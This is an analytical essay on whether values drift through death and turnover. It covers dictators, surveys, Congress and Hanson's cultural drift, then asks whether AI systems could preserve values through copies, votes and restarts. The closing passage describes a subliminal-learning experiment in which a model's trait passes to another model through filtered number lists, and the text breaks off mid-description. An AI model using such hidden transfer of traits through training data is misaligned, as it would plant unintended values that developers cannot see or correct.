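The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* summarises his *The totalitarian threat* (2008) as arguing that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In draft extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

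Caplan attributes these changes to later leaders seeing that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian state needs successors who believe in it. But to keep up with its rivals, it has to let future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn demoralises them. In a later Econlib post (2010), Caplan blamed the Soviet collapse on a "half-hearted" generation of communists like Gorbachev. He thought Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and kept power.

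On this account, death is only part of the cause. It brings in a new ruler, but the comparison with richer countries turns that ruler against the system. Caplan therefore worries about world government as well as technologies that would solve the problem of succession. A regime with no foreign rivals might keep its aims through many deaths. He puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The organisation, which advises people on careers, thinks the risk is much lower.

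In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan also quotes a reader who offers another explanation, that dictators eliminate anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves, so only milder people are left to succeed them. If that were a general rule, each handover would tend to make a regime milder.

Soviet history doesn't follow that rule. Lenin's death in 1924 opened the way for Stalin, who killed far more people, although Lenin had dictated a letter urging the party to remove Stalin as general secretary.

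### From Stalin to Khrushchev

Stalin died in March 1953 without a designated heir. Within weeks the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. By the end of the year they had arrested and shot Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. The party's ruling committee forced out Stalin's immediate successor, Georgy Malenkov, in February 1955 (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022, *After Putin*). Nikita Khrushchev became the dominant leader, and in 1956 he denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to party delegates.

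Much else stayed the same. The Communist Party allowed no rivals, and the state kept control of the factories and farms. Later in 1956 Khrushchev sent tanks to crush an uprising in Hungary. In 1961 the party adopted a programme promising that people then alive would live under full communism. The party kept its declared goal after Stalin died, and the biggest change was that the government was willing to kill fewer people to reach it.

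It isn't clear that anyone's values had changed, either. Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges. He may have hated them and hidden it, as Kuran thinks many citizens of dictatorships do. In that case the regime's values drifted because Stalin died, even though Khrushchev's stayed the same. But Khrushchev and his colleagues may also have just wanted to stay alive, and behaved differently because their circumstances had changed. Stalin had given them all reason to fear him, and they were all safer if the loser of a power struggle could expect to survive it. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension.

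Values may also have had little to do with who won the struggle. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) says that his book about the struggles after Stalin and Mao contradicts the conventional scholarship, in which reformers defeated conservatives. He thinks the struggles were decided by the three things in the book's title, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*. If he is right, a country may get a milder ruler because the milder candidate happened to have more allies in the army.

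Later Soviet handovers also make it hard to attribute changes in a regime's aims to death alone. Khrushchev was still alive when Leonid Brezhnev replaced him and reversed much of his liberalisation. After Brezhnev died in 1982, Yuri Andropov and then Konstantin Chernenko, who belonged to nearly the same generation as Brezhnev, changed little before they died too. The large changes came under Gorbachev, who was 20 years younger than Chernenko.

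### After a death in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, looked at what usually happens. They found 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and compared them with autocrats who left in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* gives their main results:

| | After a natural death | After other exits |
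|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the difference to who remains after the ruler is gone. A coup or revolt usually means that powerful people or the public had already turned against the government. When a ruler dies of natural causes, most of the people around him chose to support him. They want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor.

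The comparison can't tell us whether a death makes a regime less stable than it would otherwise have been. Revolts often bring down the ruler and the regime together, so almost anything looks harmless beside them. A better comparison would be with similar regimes whose rulers lived. The survival figures give a rough substitute. About 13 percent of the regimes fell by the year after the death. To get from 87 percent surviving to 76 percent over the next four years, only about 3 percent of the remaining regimes had to fall each year. A ruler's death may therefore be followed by a period of real danger, even though most regimes come through it. (The weakest regimes would probably fall first in any case, which would account for part of the difference.)

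Regimes that depend on one person are more likely to collapse when that person dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of those with strong parties or other institutions. Of all the regimes that collapsed after a leader's death, 70 percent were replaced by another autocracy.

All these figures measure whether regimes survive. Stalin's death would count as continuity, because the Communist Party stayed in power. So would the death in September 2016 of Islam Karimov, who had ruled Uzbekistan since independence. His prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over smoothly. Over the next few years he released some political prisoners and eased restrictions on currency exchange, while keeping firm control of the country.

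Policy often shifts when a ruler leaves office. In later work, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who had ruled for 20 years or more. But repression also tends to rise towards the end of a long rule, so, as they acknowledge, the easing may be partly a return to normal.

### Using deaths as an experiment

It is hard to tell whether a ruler caused a change in policy, because crises often bring down rulers. If the economy collapses, the army seizes power and growth then recovers, the new general may not have caused the recovery. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy.

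Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* describes a study of 1,108 leaders from 130 countries, of whom 65 died in office from illness and 12 in accidents. The study tested whether economic growth changed unusually when leaders died. The average change in growth would not have shown whether leaders mattered, because some successors are better than the dead leader and others are worse. If growth rose by 3 points after one death and fell by 3 points after another, the average change would be zero, although both leaders had mattered.

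A simple way around this is to square the changes. Suppose that growth varies randomly from year to year with a variance of *σ*², and that each year is independent of the others. If leaders make no difference, then

variance of (average growth in the five years after − average growth in the five years before) = 2*σ*²/5

If the squared changes around leaders' deaths are much larger than this on average, leaders probably matter.

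Jones and Olken found that a ruler's death can change a country's economic growth, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. They also found effects on policy, particularly monetary policy. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* reports that China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death, but warns that a single case could be a coincidence.

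These results are good evidence that it matters who rules, but growth is a poor measure of values. Deng may have wanted a rich and powerful China under Communist Party rule as much as Mao did, but disagreed with him about how to achieve it. A successor may also want the same things as the dead ruler and be better at achieving them. Choices about monetary policy reflect a ruler's intentions more directly, but they too depend on beliefs about how the economy works.

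### How long would rulers last without ageing?

If death ends few dictatorships, abolishing it would not prolong them much. Finnveden and colleagues contrast Caplan's view with an estimate by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Sandberg described the calculation in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018) as *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

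He applied a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders. A model of this kind estimates how a ruler's risk of losing power depends on age and on time in office. In its simplest form,

risk of losing power this year = usual risk after that many years in office × *e*^(*β* × age)

where *β* measures how steeply the risk rises with age. If *β* were 0.03, a 70-year-old would face about 2.5 times the risk of a 40-year-old who had ruled for equally long. Once a researcher has estimated *β*, they can keep each ruler's age fixed and calculate how long the rulers would last.

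Sandberg said that authoritarian rulers hold power for about 12 years on average, so four more years would be an increase of a third. Their risk of losing power is high when they take over, falls as they get rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Most are brought down by ambitious people around them, and few die of natural causes.

He was describing work in progress and gave no margin of error. The method also becomes less reliable the longer rulers live, because any estimate for a 150-year-old dictator must be extrapolated from data on much younger rulers.

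Even if four years is right, the average could conceal a large effect on a few rulers. Suppose that rivals overthrow 95 of 100 dictators, whether or not they age, and the other five die of old age:

| | Number | Years in power now | Years in power without ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overthrown | 95 | 11 | 11 |
| Die of old age | 5 | 31 | 111 |
| Average of all 100 | | 12 | 16 |

The average rises by four years because five rulers each gain 80. Those five rulers' share of all the years of dictatorship would rise from 13 percent to 35 percent. They matter far more than the other 95 to the question of whether a regime could keep its aims for centuries.

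Old age seems to matter most for the rulers who last longest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years in the post-Cold War period, up to 2019. Most often, these rulers left office by dying, which happened in 31 percent of cases. The share was 40 percent among rulers who had also concentrated power in their own hands, and 50 percent among those of them who were at least 65.

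If half of these older strongmen leave office by dying, and the other dangers stay the same, abolishing death would roughly halve their yearly risk of losing power. Their remaining time in office would roughly double, which could mean decades but not thousands of years.

Caplan is much more confident about Stalin. Wiblin and Harris report that he sees an 80 percent chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. They were writing 65 years after Stalin's death, so his estimate implies a risk of losing power of only about 0.3 percent a year. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's older strongmen ruled for 36 years on average. If they had about 16 years left after 20 years in power, roughly 6 percent left office each year, half of them by dying. Excluding deaths, the risk would be about 3 percent a year, and a ruler would have about a 13 percent chance of lasting another 65 years. For the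 average dictator in Sandberg's data, with a yearly risk of about 8 percent, the chance would be less than 1 percent.

Stalin may have been safer than any of these rulers, but the calculation also leaves out a danger that immortality would create. A general who expects an old ruler to die in five years can wait. If the ruler will never die, the general has to give up his ambitions or plan a coup.

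Medical advances may already be keeping dictators alive for longer. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup tests this as one of three explanations for why the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. But the average would also rise if dictators came to power when they were older, and in that case we could infer little from it about how long they can keep power.

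### Choosing an heir

A ruler who wants his aims to outlive him could choose a successor and train them for years, but few do. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that a named heir can gather supporters and take power early, and that the choice may anger others who wanted the job.

In 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years, made Kassym-Jomart Tokayev president and kept control from behind the scenes. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of his remaining post and arrested some of his allies. In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak's plan to pass power to his son helped turn the elite against him before the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

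A ruler is safer naming no successor, but power then goes to whoever wins the struggle after the ruler's death, as in Moscow in 1953. Rulers have little control over what comes next whether or not they name a successor.

A ruler also has reason to avoid talented deputies, who may run the country better but are also better at plotting. Suppose an able deputy has a 4 percent chance each year of overthrowing the ruler, and a 90 percent chance of holding the regime together if he takes over when the ruler dies. For a mediocre deputy, the figures are 1 percent and 60 percent. A ruler with 20 years to live has a 44 percent chance of dying in office with the able deputy, and 82 percent with the mediocre one. The chance that the ruler dies in office and the regime then survives is 40 percent with the able deputy and 49 percent with the mediocre one. So even a ruler who cared only about handing over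 a lasting regime would choose the mediocre deputy.

That may be one reason many successors of strongmen seem less skilled at keeping control, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe. A deputy may also obey a ruler without agreeing with him.

Hereditary rule avoids part of the problem. If the throne always goes to the eldest son, everyone knows who comes next, and a young heir has time to wait. The Kim family has passed power in North Korea from father to son twice. But a king who follows the rule gives up the chance to choose someone who shares his aims, and sons often don't. The Romanovs kept the Russian throne while their policies changed from father to son. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs whom his father had kept in bondage, and his own son, Alexander III, undid several of Alexander II's other reforms.

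## What changes values besides death and hidden minds?

Russia was losing the Crimean War when Alexander II succeeded his father in 1855, and the defeat convinced many officials that a country built on serfdom could not keep up with Britain and France. His father's death made him tsar, but it doesn't explain why he freed the serfs. If outside pressures such as defeats and new technologies cause most value change, they would also change the values of people who never died.

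### Economic security

Inglehart argued that people's values reflect their childhood conditions, and called this the socialisation hypothesis. He combined it with a scarcity hypothesis, that people give priority to whatever they are short of. On this view, hungry people care most about food and safety, and people who have both start to care about self-expression.

The two hypotheses predict different timing. Suppose a poor country becomes rich and safe in 1960 and stays that way. If only scarcity mattered, people of every age would change their priorities within a few years. If only childhood conditions mattered, average priorities would not start to change until 1980, when people born in 1960 turn 20, and would keep changing until about 2040, when the last people born before 1960 turn 80. Death matters only in the second case, where it removes the people who grew up poor.

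The European surveys fit a mixture of the two, since cohorts moved up and down together but the oldest generally remained the most materialist.

A harder test is whether the same thing happens outside Europe. According to Roughly Daily's *Your values become your destiny*, when Inglehart was organising a worldwide survey in 1981, he wanted to know whether farmers who escaped poverty would come to think like people who had joined the middle class before them. If they did, countries' values should have become more alike as poor countries grew richer.

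In *World Value Drift*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions from the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. Overall, the countries' values moved further apart. They diverged fastest on questions about the individual's freedom from the group, such as whether homosexuality, euthanasia and divorce are justifiable and how important it is for children to be obedient. Divergence was not clearly faster or slower on questions that contrasted religious values with secular ones.

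The spread between countries' average views on homosexuality more than doubled. People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more accepting, while averages in Africa and Asia hardly moved. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 percent in the first survey to 18 percent in the latest, while in Pakistan the share rose from 32 to 49 percent. People in both countries die and pass on their values imperfectly, so mortality can't explain why the two countries moved in opposite directions.

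Economic security doesn't fully explain changes in values either. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Acceptance rose in both places, as Inglehart would have expected, but the gap between them grew by half.

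A defender of Inglehart could reply that Hong Kong became rich later, so more of its older residents grew up poor. If so, the gap should narrow as they die. The divergence has already slowed, and on the seven questions where it was greatest, it mostly levelled off after the fifth of the World Values Survey's seven waves. The eighth wave, dated 2024–2026, should help show whether convergence has begun.

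Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. That fits the theory in *Cultural Evolution* (Galor, Klemp and Wainstock, 2026) that people who adapt to a common environment come to share a culture, while differences in the diversity of their ancestors keep societies culturally different. But neighbours often share a religion and a history too, and countries with similar religions have similar values even when they are far apart.

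### Technology and ways of living

Most foragers could store little, so it was hard for anyone to become much richer than everyone else. Farmers had granaries and herds, which a strong man could seize or a king could tax. Over thousands of years, many farming societies developed slavery and hereditary rule, along with beliefs that justified them. It seems more plausible that farming made hierarchy profitable and people's values followed than that foragers first came to value hierarchy and then took up farming to get it.

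Societies that use the same technology can still hold very different values. Farmers in India and southern China have long grown similar crops in similar climates, but vegetarianism has been far more common in India for centuries.

Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so where farmers used ploughs, men tended to do the field work while women worked at home. In 2013 the economists Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that people descended from plough-using societies have less equal views about gender roles today. This held even when they compared children of immigrants who grew up in the same country. If the finding is right, a technology can shape a society's values, and families can preserve those values long after the technology has gone.

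Technology can also speed up change within a single lifetime. Martin Luther wrote his attack on the sale of indulgences in 1517, and printers soon spread his pamphlets across Germany. By the 1530s many towns had become Protestant, although most of their adults had grown up Catholic, so deaths alone can't explain the change. But the council or local prince often decided a town's religion, so a town's conversion doesn't show that most residents' values had changed by then.

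### Argument and persuasion

MacAskill thinks the most important ways to improve people's moral views are reason, reflection and empathy, and using them to persuade others. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in value change so far.

Historians disagree about whether economic interests explain the abolition of the British slave trade. Campaigners formed a national committee in 1787 and organised petitions and a sugar boycott, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Eric Williams argued that abolition succeeded because the sugar colonies were in economic decline, so Britain had less to lose. Seymour Drescher replied that the colonies were still valuable when Parliament voted, and that abolition was against Britain's economic interests.

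If Drescher is right, the campaign probably changed what many living people cared about, or at least what they would make sacrifices for. But people had made moral arguments against slavery long before 1787, so something besides the arguments must explain why so many Britons began to act on them then. Hanson's doubt could still be justified either way, since most of the people who signed petitions and gave up sugar were not experts.

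### Competition between groups and between ideas

Anthropologists who study cultural evolution define culture as the knowledge, technology, values, beliefs and norms that people can pass to their children and to one another (Nunn, 2022, *History as Evolution*). Some cultures spread further than others, and this can change a population's values even if every parent passes them on perfectly. According to MacAskill, this can happen through one culture conquering another, attracting more immigrants, coping better with a new environment, or its members having more children.

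Suppose a religious community makes up 0.1 percent of a country and doubles every 20 years, while the number of other people stays the same. After 200 years the community has doubled ten times and makes up slightly more than half the population. This can happen without anyone dying, changing their mind or rejecting their parents' faith.

Ideas also compete, and the ones that spread most may not be good for the people who hold them. An idea that stops people from having children can't last if children learn it only from their parents, but it can if people also learn it from friends or strangers. On Memetics (2024) compares such ideas to parasites and argues that they have become more common because people no longer get most of their ideas from their families.

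### Do organisations change while their members stay?

Hanson objects that agents drift even if they don't die. His examples include firms, clubs, cities and nations, which can last indefinitely but often change their values a great deal. He adds that individuals change during their lives too.

The organisations are weaker evidence against the argument about death than they seem. A club outlives its members by replacing them, so if the argument is right, we should expect the club's values to change. A counterexample would be an organisation that changed its values while keeping the same members.

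The US House of Representatives is a useful place to look for other causes of changing values, because its members vote in public and leave at different times. The two parties moved further apart between 1996 and 2008. Judging by members' votes, about half of the change came from sitting members becoming more extreme, and half from newcomers who were more extreme than the people they replaced. But Congress votes on different bills each year, so a member whose views haven't changed can look more extreme if party leaders bring more divisive bills to a vote.

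*Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) avoided this problem by using candidates' answers to a public questionnaire that repeated many of the same questions every election year. On a scale from −1 to 1, Republican candidates moved right by an average of only 0.008 from one election to the next, and Democrats didn't move at all. Replacement accounted for nearly all of the growing gap between the parties, mostly because new Republicans were more conservative than the ones who left.

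Other political scientists disagree about the proportions. Moskowitz and colleagues cite Theriault's estimate that changes in sitting members' positions produced about a third of the polarisation in Congress, and Bonica's view that such changes were the main cause in the Senate from the late 1990s. The questionnaire evidence is also limited, because only about 28 percent of the period's House members filled it in at least twice, and a politician who fears accusations of flip-flopping may repeat an old answer after changing their mind.

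Candidates did change their answers in response to events. After the September 11 attacks, close to half of those who answered in both 2000 and 2002 had switched to supporting more money for military intelligence, and only three had switched the other way. Most of those who switched to supporting more money probably cared about safety as much as before, but now thought the country was in more danger.

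Replacement of members of Congress seems to bring the parties closer together as well as push them apart. *Polarization lost* (2022) covers a period around the 1920s when the parties moved closer together, and likewise attributes more of the change to new members than to sitting members changing their positions.

The evidence so far favours the argument about death, since an assembly's values appear to change mainly when its members are replaced. But most members of Congress leave because they retire or lose an election. If a medicine had kept every member alive since 1996, Republican voters could still have replaced moderates with conservatives. Turnover allowed the House's values to change, and the voters and party activists who chose the new members determined how they changed.

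The Supreme Court is closer to the counterexample Hanson needs. Most long-serving justices moved significantly to the left or right, and Epstein and colleagues conclude that the Court can change the law without any change in its membership. The House and the Court may differ partly because the candidates' answers were mostly two or four years apart, while many justices served for decades.

The evidence from firms is harder to interpret. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson says that firms stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for less than 20 years, and that they fall mostly because their cultures go bad. One of his readers offers a simpler explanation, which is that firms usually need some luck to get into the index and that luck doesn't last. Even if Hanson is right, a firm's culture may have gone bad because the people who created it left. Another reader, commenting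 on Hanson's objection to MacAskill, lists the departure of founders among the reasons that firms decay.

Hanson also says that two-thirds of firms' attempts to change their cultures fail, although chief executives have the power and the incentive to succeed. This suggests an organisation's values can change even when nobody can steer them, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from new staff.

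### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson has since argued that the world's culture will eventually collapse because of what he calls cultural drift, in which norms move away from those that help a society survive and grow. This differs from value drift, because a community that knowingly chose to have few children, and never regretted it, would have drifted in Hanson's sense without anyone's values changing against their wishes.

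*Our Big Oops* offers an explanation for why cultures avoided this problem in the past. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and were largely independent. If one adopted a harmful norm, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it and its neighbours took over. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture that elites share worldwide. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who push for changes that have little to do with survival.

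A made-up example shows why cultural variety matters. Suppose each culture has a 20 percent chance per century of adopting a norm that will eventually ruin it. With 1,000 independent cultures, about 800 avoid such a norm in a given century and can replace the rest. With only one culture, the chance that everyone adopts such a norm is 20 percent in one century and 67 percent over five.

This almost reverses the argument about death. MacAskill thinks the deaths of individuals help keep values changing. Hanson argues that the deaths of whole cultures used to keep values within bounds, and that values drift now because those deaths have become rare.

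His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), whose populations have been doubling about every 20 years, would then take over within a few centuries, much as Christians did in the Roman Empire.

Some critics accept that norms have changed but deny that this is drift. A reader of Overcoming Bias points out that the change has a direction, and suggests that it comes from selection at two levels, with individuals doing what benefits them at the expense of the group. On Memetics also attributes falling birth rates to selection, in this case among ideas that spread between peers. Whether the change is drift or selection affects the forecast, because a random change may reverse by luck, while selection will probably continue until something opposes it.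 Hanson allows for some predictable change. He thinks people may be returning to the ways of their forager ancestors, with more leisure and less religion.

Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly maladapted but considers the collapse of innovation the weakest part of his case. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. The cultural evolution researchers Boyd and Richerson think science now depends less on population than village innovation once did, because universities and other institutions have made science more efficient. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

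A LessWrong post, *Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies, cultural selection is working as it should. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their culture that would be lost, and that Romans who liked their culture had reason to prevent its fall. His answer is reasonable, but it turns his complaint into a more ordinary one, that future people will not value what people value now.

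### If nobody died

Suppose that a medicine abolishes death tomorrow. What happens to a society's values then depends on which explanation is right, and on whether people go on having children:

| Cause of change | Nobody dies, births continue | Nobody dies, births stop |
|---|---|---|
| Present scarcity | People of all ages change their priorities when their circumstances change | The same |
| Childhood conditions | Only newcomers shift the average | No change |
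| New technology | Values change as new ways of living reward different ones | The same, but more slowly if adults adapt less easily than children |
| Argument | People change their minds as they meet new arguments | The same, except for arguments that only the young would accept |
| Competition between groups | Groups with more children gain ground | Groups gain ground only by conversion or force |
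| Competition between ideas | Ideas that spread easily win | The same |
| Weaker selection among cultures | Harmful norms last until groups with more children outgrow the rest | Harmful norms can last indefinitely |

Of these causes, only childhood conditions would stop changing values altogether if people no longer died, and only if births stopped too. The panel studies suggest that childhood conditions explain many attitudes well, because most adults make few lasting changes over four years. But the people studied already lived in rich, literate countries, and none went through anything like the adoption of farming. It is much less certain how much such an upheaval would change a settled adult.

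## Would AI systems be free of death and turnover?

People still die, but an AI developer can already save a model, leave it on a disk for years and restart it unchanged. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would let an institution keep its values for millions of years.

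### Copies and backups

When one person teaches values to another, small changes can go unnoticed. A computer stores everything as ones and zeros, so a copy is either identical or contains definite errors, which other computers can find and repair. The simplest way is to store each digit three times and use the majority value. Finnveden and colleagues note that engineers have much more efficient codes, which can make errors as rare as desired with modest extra storage.

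Backups in different places protect against fires and earthquakes. Suppose each storage site has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and the operators rebuild any destroyed site by the end of the year. With three sites, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is one in a million, so over a million years it would probably happen at least once. With five sites, the chance of it happening in a million years is 0.01 percent.

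This assumes that the sites fail independently. The remaining dangers would be a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack, either of which could destroy all five at once.

### Majority votes

An institution could also use several copies to make decisions. Suppose each copy decides wrongly 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two copies are:

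3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03 percent

With five copies, the error rate is 0.001 percent. Each further pair of copies makes errors roughly 30 times rarer, so an institution could make several hundred times as many decisions with the same expected number of errors by adding only four copies.

Identical copies that receive the same information will tend to make the same mistakes, however. Suppose that in 0.5 percent of cases something misleads every copy at once, and that the rest of each copy's errors are independent:

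| Copies voting | Error rate if errors are independent | Error rate if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

The error rate in the last column never falls below 0.5 percent, however many copies vote. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest using systems with slightly different backgrounds, and they recommend voting only as a protection against drift that is effectively random. If every copy drifts in the same direction, the majority does too. Similarly, a small bias in copying can change a large society in which random errors cancel out.

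### Restarting an earlier version

When the government opened free schools, Clara's trustees couldn't ask her whether she would rather pay for university scholarships or for school meals abroad. Copying might solve this problem. Finnveden and colleagues give the Bible as another example of the problem, because its authors didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies created.

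Their solution is to store a whole mind that can consider new cases. It could be an emulation of a human brain, which nobody can make yet, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. Suppose Clara trained such a system in 2050. In 2300, the people or AI systems in charge start the 2050 version, tell it about the free schools, record its decision and shut it down. They start the same 2050 version again for the next hard case, so it can't drift between cases.

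The AI system still has to learn about the world of 2300 before it can decide, and whoever briefs it could influence its decision. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies, giving each the facts in a different order, and letting them discuss the case. If the copies can't agree, the institution could choose a safe option, even if it isn't the best.

The same approach could work for everyday tasks. An institution could reset its AI systems often when a task doesn't require a long memory. When a task does require one, as research does, copies that had spent less time on the subject could supervise those doing the work. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some of this would be seriously unethical if the systems were conscious in the way people are.

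A restarted system can be perfectly consistent without reflecting Clara's values. If she never chose between scholarships and school meals, the system may favor one because of an accident of its training, and every restart will reproduce that preference.

### Values that shift through learning

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction can ensure that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but that a system's values could still change because of something it has correctly learned.

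Human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and the values of advanced AI systems may be too. If so, it may be hard to let a system keep learning without changing its values. If the system's goals were kept in a separate file, its operators could protect the file and let the system learn anything.

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital. Its concern for patients consists of thousands of learned habits, such as answering calls quickly, believing people who say they are in pain, and being careful with addictive drugs, rather than an explicit rule in its code. Over the years it learns that some patients exaggerate their pain, that many recover faster if nurses make them get up and walk, and that relatives often give bad advice. These lessons are all true, and the system adjusts a habit after each one. After ten years it routinely overrules its patients,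 which the original version would have refused to do. Error correction wouldn't prevent this change, because it came from learning true things and not from computer errors.

An agent's goal can also become unclear when the agent adopts a more accurate picture of the world in which the terms of the goal no longer clearly apply to anything. The AI researcher Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011.

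Medicine went through something similar. Surgeons had long accepted that they must not remove vital organs from a living person. For most of history, a person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so nobody had to decide which of them determined death. Then ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and it was no longer clear whether the rule applied to these patients. Many countries decided to treat brain death as death, but a country that decided otherwise could also have claimed to be following the rule.

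Restarting an earlier AI system would not avoid such a crisis, because the system can't judge the new case until it has learned the new facts. It may resolve the crisis in a way its makers would accept, but being an exact copy doesn't guarantee that.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to avoid, though they admit they can't identify and exclude every source. Some of their most dependable measures are also the most extreme, such as forbidding philosophical inquiry that might unsettle the institution's values, or halting technological progress so that fewer new cases arise.

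### Software that lasts but stops being useful

Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that computer software is already immortal, yet it "consistently rots". A program from 1995 may be unchanged, but it needs an operating system that few computers still run. It may save files that nobody else can open, and criminals may have found its security flaws.

One reply is that people can preserve the environment a program runs in as well as the program itself. Enthusiasts play games from the 1980s on emulators, programs that imitate old hardware. An AI model should be easier to preserve than most software, because running it requires little more than its weights and a program that does the right arithmetic.

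This only partly answers Hanson, because software can be out of date even if it still runs perfectly. A tax program from 1995, for example, may still work, but it will apply the tax rules of 1995. A preserved AI system would keep its values but lack information about newer laws, weapons and frauds. An institution that relied on it for everything would do badly against better-informed rivals, but updating it would risk changing its values. One compromise is to have newer systems do the work and use the old one only to decide what that work should achieve.

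Hanson adds that software's values often change. They usually change because the owners wanted something different and released a new version. So far, AI systems have also changed mainly in this way.

### Turnover by choice

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and retired it in July 2025. OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-4.5 to software developers in February 2025 and withdrew it that July.

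AI systems could have much less turnover than people, but at present they have much more. Models don't wear out, but developers replace them with newer ones that are more capable or cheaper to run. A company that still offered only its 2023 model would have lost most of its customers. If each model lasts two years, a century contains 50 handovers. If each handover has a 99 percent chance of preserving the original values, the chance that they last the century is about 60 percent. A dynasty whose rulers each lasted 25 years would have only four handovers, which raises the chance to 96 percent.

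Developers can at least keep the old models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Alibaba has done with many of its Qwen models, anyone can download them, and the developer can't take back all the copies.

A stored model has no more influence than Clara's letters in a drawer. But a developer who regretted a change could restart the old model, which would be much easier than working out a dead founder's views from her letters. This chance to recover earlier values could matter a great deal over many handovers, like those at Clara's school.

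### What a new model inherits

Developers usually build a new model from scratch rather than improving a copy of its predecessor. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how they typically do this. They first train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which leaves it able to play many characters. They then train it to play one, a helpful assistant, using examples of good conversations, rewards based on people's ratings, and a written specification of how the assistant should behave.

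The old model may help train the new one by writing examples or rating answers. When it does, it passes on its values much as a teacher does. The developers can change the examples and ratings whenever they like.

Models can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigated an effect that Cloud and colleagues had reported in 2025. Nief and Fu's team instructed a model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.) They then asked the second copy questions such as what its favourite animal was.

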